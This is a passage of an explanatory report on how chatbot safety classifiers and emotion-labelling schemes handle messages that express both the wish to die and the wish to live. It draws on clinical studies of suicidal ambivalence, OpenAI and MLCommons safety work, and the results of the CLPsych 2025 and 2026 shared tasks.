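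Barrett and colleagues expect AI to become more reliable if researchers test the same varied data under different theories and include the voice, the words and the context. To test for mixed feelings, a team could film people at a graduation or on the day they leave home and ask each of them what they feel. It could then test a system on the face alone, on the face with the voice and words, and on a description of the occasion without video. If the system does as well with the description as with the video, it is relying on general information about graduations and will miss the graduate who is simply glad to leave.

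## Safety classifiers and messages from people in distress

A chatbot that misses the sadness in a message about a new job will probably just sound tactless. Missing one of two feelings matters far more when someone writes that they want to die and also that they want to see their daughter grow up. Companies that run chatbots use safety classifiers, programs that check messages for signs of danger, to decide which conversations need special handling. Most emotion datasets put one label on each message. Some safety classifiers do the same, while others can mark a message with several kinds of risk, but marking several risks is different from representing two opposed feelings.

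### What the schemes record

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes AILuminate, a safety test for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes more than 24,000 test prompts in twelve hazard categories, including hate, privacy, violent crimes, and suicide and self-harm. The test mainly measures how prone a chatbot is to respond hazardously to malicious or vulnerable users. Because its categories describe the danger in an exchange and its grades apply to the chatbot, neither records what the user feels.

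A planned addition would come closer. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, a company that grew out of a Stanford medical school laboratory has devised a way to grade the level of suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) in each prompt. Clinicians could then judge whether a reply suits the state of the person who asked. But this is a single scale of severity, so someone with strong reasons to live and someone with none could get the same grade.

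OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three areas of concern about the user: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance on AI. According to a footnote, some messages show signs of more than one type of risk and count under each. "You're the only one I can talk to, and I don't want to be here any more" would probably count as both emotional reliance and possible suicidal thinking. If the writer added that they had promised to take their brother to the football on Saturday, that promise would not fit any of the three categories.

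Clinicians have recorded the wish to live and the wish to die separately for decades. The Scale for Suicide Ideation, which a clinician fills in during an interview, has one item for each wish, rated as none, weak, or moderate to strong. *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, a guide to suicide risk interviews, recommends a simpler method in which the clinician asks the patient to rate each wish from 1 to 10, asks about the reasons behind it, and tracks the two ratings separately over time.

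### Wanting to live and wanting to die

In 1977, Maria Kovacs and Aaron Beck separately measured the wish to live and the wish to die in patients admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. Patients whose wish to die was stronger had made the attempt with more serious intent. Kovacs and Beck proposed that suicidal people struggle internally between the two wishes, and later surveys suggest that most do. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* cites a sample of 888 people who had attempted suicide, 85.4 per cent of whom had been ambivalent about wanting to die. Teismann, Britton and Forkmann (2024), in *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, cite another survey in which 94 per cent of suicidal people said they had at some time debated with themselves whether to live or die. People answered from memory, and those who died couldn't answer, so the figures may not hold for everyone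 at risk.

Weighing living against dying is ambivalence, as the first section uses the term. A person can do this in a flat, numb mood, so a classifier that looks only for strong emotion could miss it.

*An Analysis of Young Clients' Communications About Their Suicidality*, a study of texts to a helpline, found ambivalence about dying in many conversations. One young person wrote that a small part of them wanted to live but that their problems seemed to overrule it. Others wrote that they didn't want to be dead and only wanted the pain to stop. Teismann and colleagues note that some people show ambivalence only through words such as "maybe" or "not now" when they talk about their intentions.

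The two wishes may also alternate. Teismann and colleagues use "ambivalence" both for having the two wishes at once and for rapid changes in which wish dominates. They cite a study in which people were questioned ten times a day for a week, and changes within the same person accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in active suicidal thinking. Because suicidal thinking can change this quickly, a program shouldn't keep only a person's latest state (see the second section). OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or harm to others that becomes clear only over time. These summaries add context about risk but don't record opposed wishes.

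### What the balance predicts

Brown and colleagues (2005), in *The Internal Struggle*, tested whether the balance between the wish to live and the wish to die predicts suicide. They followed 5,814 psychiatric outpatients at the University of Pennsylvania for a median of ten years, during which 44 died by suicide. The researchers scored each wish 0 for none, 1 for weak and 2 for moderate to strong, then subtracted the wish-to-live score from the wish-to-die score.

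| Wish to die | Wish to live | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate to strong (2) | None (0) | 2 |
| Moderate to strong (2) | Weak (1) | 1 |
| Weak (1) | None (0) | 1 |
| Moderate to strong (2) | Moderate to strong (2) | 0 |
| Weak (1) | Weak (1) | 0 |
| None (0) | None (0) | 0 |

Patients with an index of 2 died by suicide at 6.51 times the rate of the others (95 per cent interval 2.89 to 14.64). For patients with an index of 1 or more, the figure was 2.68. The index still predicted suicide after adjusting for age, unemployment, past attempts, psychiatric hospital stays, bipolar disorder and major depression. It was unrelated to deaths from natural causes, so it wasn't simply a marker of poor health.

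The simple subtraction predicted deaths over many years, but this supports using a net score less than it first appears to. The highest value can arise in only one way, from a moderate to strong wish to die with no wish to live, so the subtraction loses no information there. But a score of 0 doesn't distinguish a patient torn between two strong wishes from one with no strong feeling either way. The study doesn't report whether these two groups fared differently, and with 44 deaths it probably couldn't have detected a difference.

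Other clinical research also offsets the wish to live against the wish to die. In *I'd Rather Be Alone*, participants rated their wish to die, their wish to live and their wish to die by suicide from 0 to 100. The researchers subtracted the wish-to-live rating from 100, then averaged the three numbers. Someone who answers 80, 80 and 80 gets (80 + 20 + 80) / 3 = 60. Someone who answers 60, 40 and 60 also gets 60, although their wish to live is half as strong.

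Separate ratings of the wish to live and the wish to die can show which has changed. Bryan, Rudd and colleagues (2016), in *The ebb and flow of the wish to live*, followed 152 soldiers who had recently attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts. The soldiers were randomly assigned to brief cognitive behavioural therapy or the usual treatment and followed for two years. In both groups, those who went on to attempt suicide had a weaker wish to live than the others, but they had a stronger wish to die only in the usual-treatment group. Bryan and colleagues conclude that the absence of a wish to live is the main driver of suicidal behaviour. Most of the soldiers were men and all the ratings were self-reports, so the study needs repeating with other people. If the finding holds, a classifier that detects only statements about dying uses the less reliable of the two signs.

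A pilot study with 30 participants provides much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Piloting an ecological momentary assessment block design to examine suicide outcomes* reports that the desire to live rose significantly over the study (p = 0.03), while the fall in the desire to die was not significant (p = 0.08). These results are too similar to show that one wish changed more than the other.

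Ambivalence isn't a sign of safety either. Naherniak, Bhaskaran and colleagues, in *Ambivalence about living and the risk for future suicide attempts*, studied 5,655 people who saw psychiatric services in the emergency departments of two Canadian hospitals. Clinicians had classified those with suicidal thoughts as having either active suicidal ideation or ambivalence about living. The odds of an attempt within six months were 3.75 times as high for people with active ideation as for people who weren't suicidal (confidence interval 2.61 to 5.34), and 2.57 times as high for people who were ambivalent (1.64 to 4.02). The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't clearly show that the ambivalent group was at lower risk than the group with active ideation. Naherniak and colleagues warn that separating the two may lead clinicians to play down ambivalence. A safety scheme that treated "ambivalent"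 as a milder category would encourage the same mistake.

### Hope at 0.8 and distress at 0.9

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "The new flat comes through in March and I really think things could get better. But I can't face another night like this one." A model that scores each emotion independently might give hope 0.8 and distress 0.9 (invented scores). A system that reports net valence would subtract distress from hope and get −0.1. If it treats anything between −0.2 and +0.2 as neutral, it would handle this message like a routine remark.

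| Message | Hope | Distress | Net | Strongest label | Distress of 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flat and the night | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | distress | flagged |
| The same, with more about the flat | 0.95 | 0.9 | +0.05 | hope | flagged |
| "The bus was late again" | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | neutral | not flagged |

The last column applies a rule that uses a separate distress score, as we recommended in the section on output formats for any decision that depends on one feeling. The rule flags both versions of the message about the flat and does not flag the one about the bus. The single-label system gets the original message about the flat right, but only by a margin of 0.1. When the writer says a little more about the flat, the system's label changes to "hope", although nothing about the night has changed.

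A person can be very distressed without wanting to die. Someone whose wedding has just fallen through could also score 0.9 for distress, and an emergency response would be inappropriate. The flag should therefore lead to a closer look, and the chatbot can ask directly whether the writer is thinking about suicide. Hope also differs from a wish to live, and a text score reflects only what the message expresses, whereas the clinicians in Pennsylvania asked every patient about both wishes. A writer who doesn't mention a reason to live may have several, so a hope score of 0 and a high distress score shouldn't be combined and treated as an index of 2.

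### Adaptive and maladaptive states in one post

The largest effort to label signs of both coping and risk in the same text comes from the Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych), which runs contests on mental health language. Its 2025 and 2026 contests used MIND, a clinical framework that describes a person's "self-states", or combinations of affect, behaviour, cognition and desire. Adaptive self-states reflect strengths and coping, and maladaptive ones reflect symptoms and risk. A post may contain either, both or neither.

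The two terms don't correspond to valence. Buyanov, Valieva and Mazurina (2026), in *psytechlab at CLPsych 2026*, used a prompt that lists grief and justifiable anger as adaptive. The Leeds message describes a mixed feeling, but it could count as wholly adaptive because crying about leaving a parent is a healthy response. The labels suit a clinical service, which needs to know how a person is coping, but they can't replace labels for opposed emotions.

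#### The 2025 contest

*Overview of the CLPsych 2025 Shared Task* (Tseriotou, Chim and colleagues, 2025) describes 437 Reddit posts from 40 users of mental health forums. Two master's students in clinical psychology marked the passages that showed each state, rated the writer's well-being from 1 to 10 and wrote summaries. Fourteen teams entered. To score how well a system found the passages, the organisers measured how close in meaning each marked passage was to the system's best match, then averaged the results. They preferred this form of recall because missing evidence about someone's mental health is worse than supplying too much.

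A length-adjusted version lowers the score of systems that return more text than the annotators marked. The table shows both versions for five of the teams.

| Team | Adaptive | Maladaptive | Adaptive, adjusted | Maladaptive, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uOttawa | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| EAIonFlux | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| MMKA | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Zissou | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
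| ResBin | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

On plain recall, 13 of the 14 teams did worse on adaptive passages than on maladaptive ones, and the other did equally well on both. ResBin found much of the despair but little of the coping, so it would often have kept only the despair in a post with both. Tseriotou and colleagues suggest that positive experiences are subtler and that language models, especially small ones, struggle with them. On the adjusted scores, however, six teams did better on adaptive passages, seven on maladaptive ones and one equally well on both. Part of the gap in plain recall probably arose because systems marked too much text as maladaptive, which raises recall without showing better understanding.

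A low average error in predicting the well-being score can hide larger errors on posts by people with serious difficulties. Team BULUSI had the lowest mean squared error overall (1.92), but its error on those posts was 3.04. Team BLUE had a higher overall error (2.26) but the lowest of any team on those posts (1.41). A service choosing by overall error would have picked BULUSI's system, although BLUE's was more accurate for the people the service most needed to notice.

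#### The 2026 contest

In the next contest, described in *Overview of the CLPsych 2026 Shared Task* (Ali, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2026), systems identified the elements of each self-state and estimated how strongly the state was present. The adaptive and maladaptive states have separate presence scores from 1 to 5, so a post can score 4 on both. The organisers ranked systems on the elements by macro F1 and on presence by root mean squared error, averaging each measure over the two states.

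*CUNY at CLPsych 2026* (Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest macro F1 of 17 teams on the elements, 0.442, against 0.247 for the organisers' baseline. The team's best presence error was 0.997, which placed it fourth. An error of one point on the five-point scale can turn a post that scores 4 on both states into one that scores 3 for coping and 5 for distress, so the balance between the states remains hard to judge. Buyanov and colleagues, whose classifier confused irrelevant sentences with meaningful ones, had a macro F1 of 0.274 and a presence error of 1.407.

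The winning team's models also returned too many elements. In the validation posts, annotators had marked 292, while one model returned 555. Even if it had found all 292, 47 per cent of its answers would have been wrong.

These results understate what AI can do in general. Because the posts are private, both teams ran open models on their own machines, and the strongest commercial models were not tested. The test covered only ten people. Neither contest gave separate scores for posts that contained both states, so the rankings share the weakness described in the section on scoring.

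### Several scores, one decision

Triage, the sorting of cases by urgency, can use several emotion scores instead of a single label. A service can take only one next step with a message: reply as usual, ask about suicide directly, or bring in a person. But recording the scores and choosing the step are separate stages, and a fixed rule can turn any number of scores into one step. The safest simple rule is to take the most urgent step that any one score triggers. Under this rule, a distress score of 0.9 leads to the direct question whatever the hope score is, and the hope score then helps to shape the reply.

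It is harder to settle whether the positive side of a message should ever lower its urgency. The Pennsylvania results suggest that a wish to live protects people, so a service with a long queue might reasonably start with those who deny any wish to live. The Canadian results are a reason not to remove anyone from the queue for expressing some hope.

False alarms are a more serious objection because messages about suicide are rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and it accepts some false positives in order to find them. That rate is 500 in every million messages. A classifier that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would flag 450 messages correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. A second detector that could raise a flag by itself,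 with the same error rate on different messages, would double the false alarms to about 2,000. A hope score that couldn't raise a flag would add none, so a system can record more emotions without bothering more people.

Annotation takes a lot of work, though. Tseriotou and colleagues found it prohibitively expensive to label whole timelines under MIND, and cut long ones down to 10 or 12 posts. Much of the work was marking passages, choosing among dozens of sub-categories and writing summaries. Two ratings per message, one for each state, would take far less time. A team could save more time by collecting the second rating only for messages that someone has already marked as distressed, plus a random sample of the others to check what that filter misses.

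More detailed records also hold more private information. Ordinary emotion classifiers should store every score, but doing so for messages from people in distress creates a record of their mental health. The CLPsych organisers banned teams from sending posts to outside AI providers for this reason. A company that stores such scores needs to limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

### Whether richer labels lead to better replies

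OpenAI's 2025 update comes closest to evidence from a working product. The company wrote detailed guides to each kind of risk with help from more than 170 clinicians and trained ChatGPT's default model on them. It estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 per cent less common. When clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies about self-harm and suicide, 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance and 39 per cent fewer about other mental health problems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives separate scores for emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, so readers can at least see whether one area got worse while another improved.

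Those gains came with new training and a different model, so it's unclear how much the finer categories contributed. The categories describe risks and good replies to them, and OpenAI doesn't report testing whether also recording a user's hope or wish to live helps. Small improvements would be hard to detect in such a test, because clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

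Ziaei Bideh and colleagues tested richer labels directly, but on the task of summarizing how a person's states changed over a series of posts. When they added predicted self-states and moments of change to the posts, consistency with the experts' summaries rose from 0.797 to 0.818, and contradiction fell from 0.696 to 0.621. The gain is small and was measured on ten people. Buyanov and colleagues found that a small, older model with a plain prompt did surprisingly well on the same two measures, and they think the measures mainly reflect a summary's form.

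Clinical practice offers an indirect reason to expect better replies. Teismann and colleagues advise therapists to acknowledge a person's reasons for dying and help them focus on their reasons for living. A chatbot that has recorded only "distress" has no reason for living to bring up. If it has also recorded the hope about the flat, it could ask about that after asking whether the writer is safe tonight. But Teismann and colleagues also say that high-quality research on suicidal ambivalence is scarce, and what helps in therapy may not help when it comes from software.

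A direct test would be fairly simple. A team could give one model the same messages three times, once with a net score, once with a distress score alone, and once with separate scores for distress and hope. Clinicians could then rate the replies without knowing which scores the model had received. The set would need plenty of messages that express both distress and hope, because the three versions should produce much the same replies to the rest.
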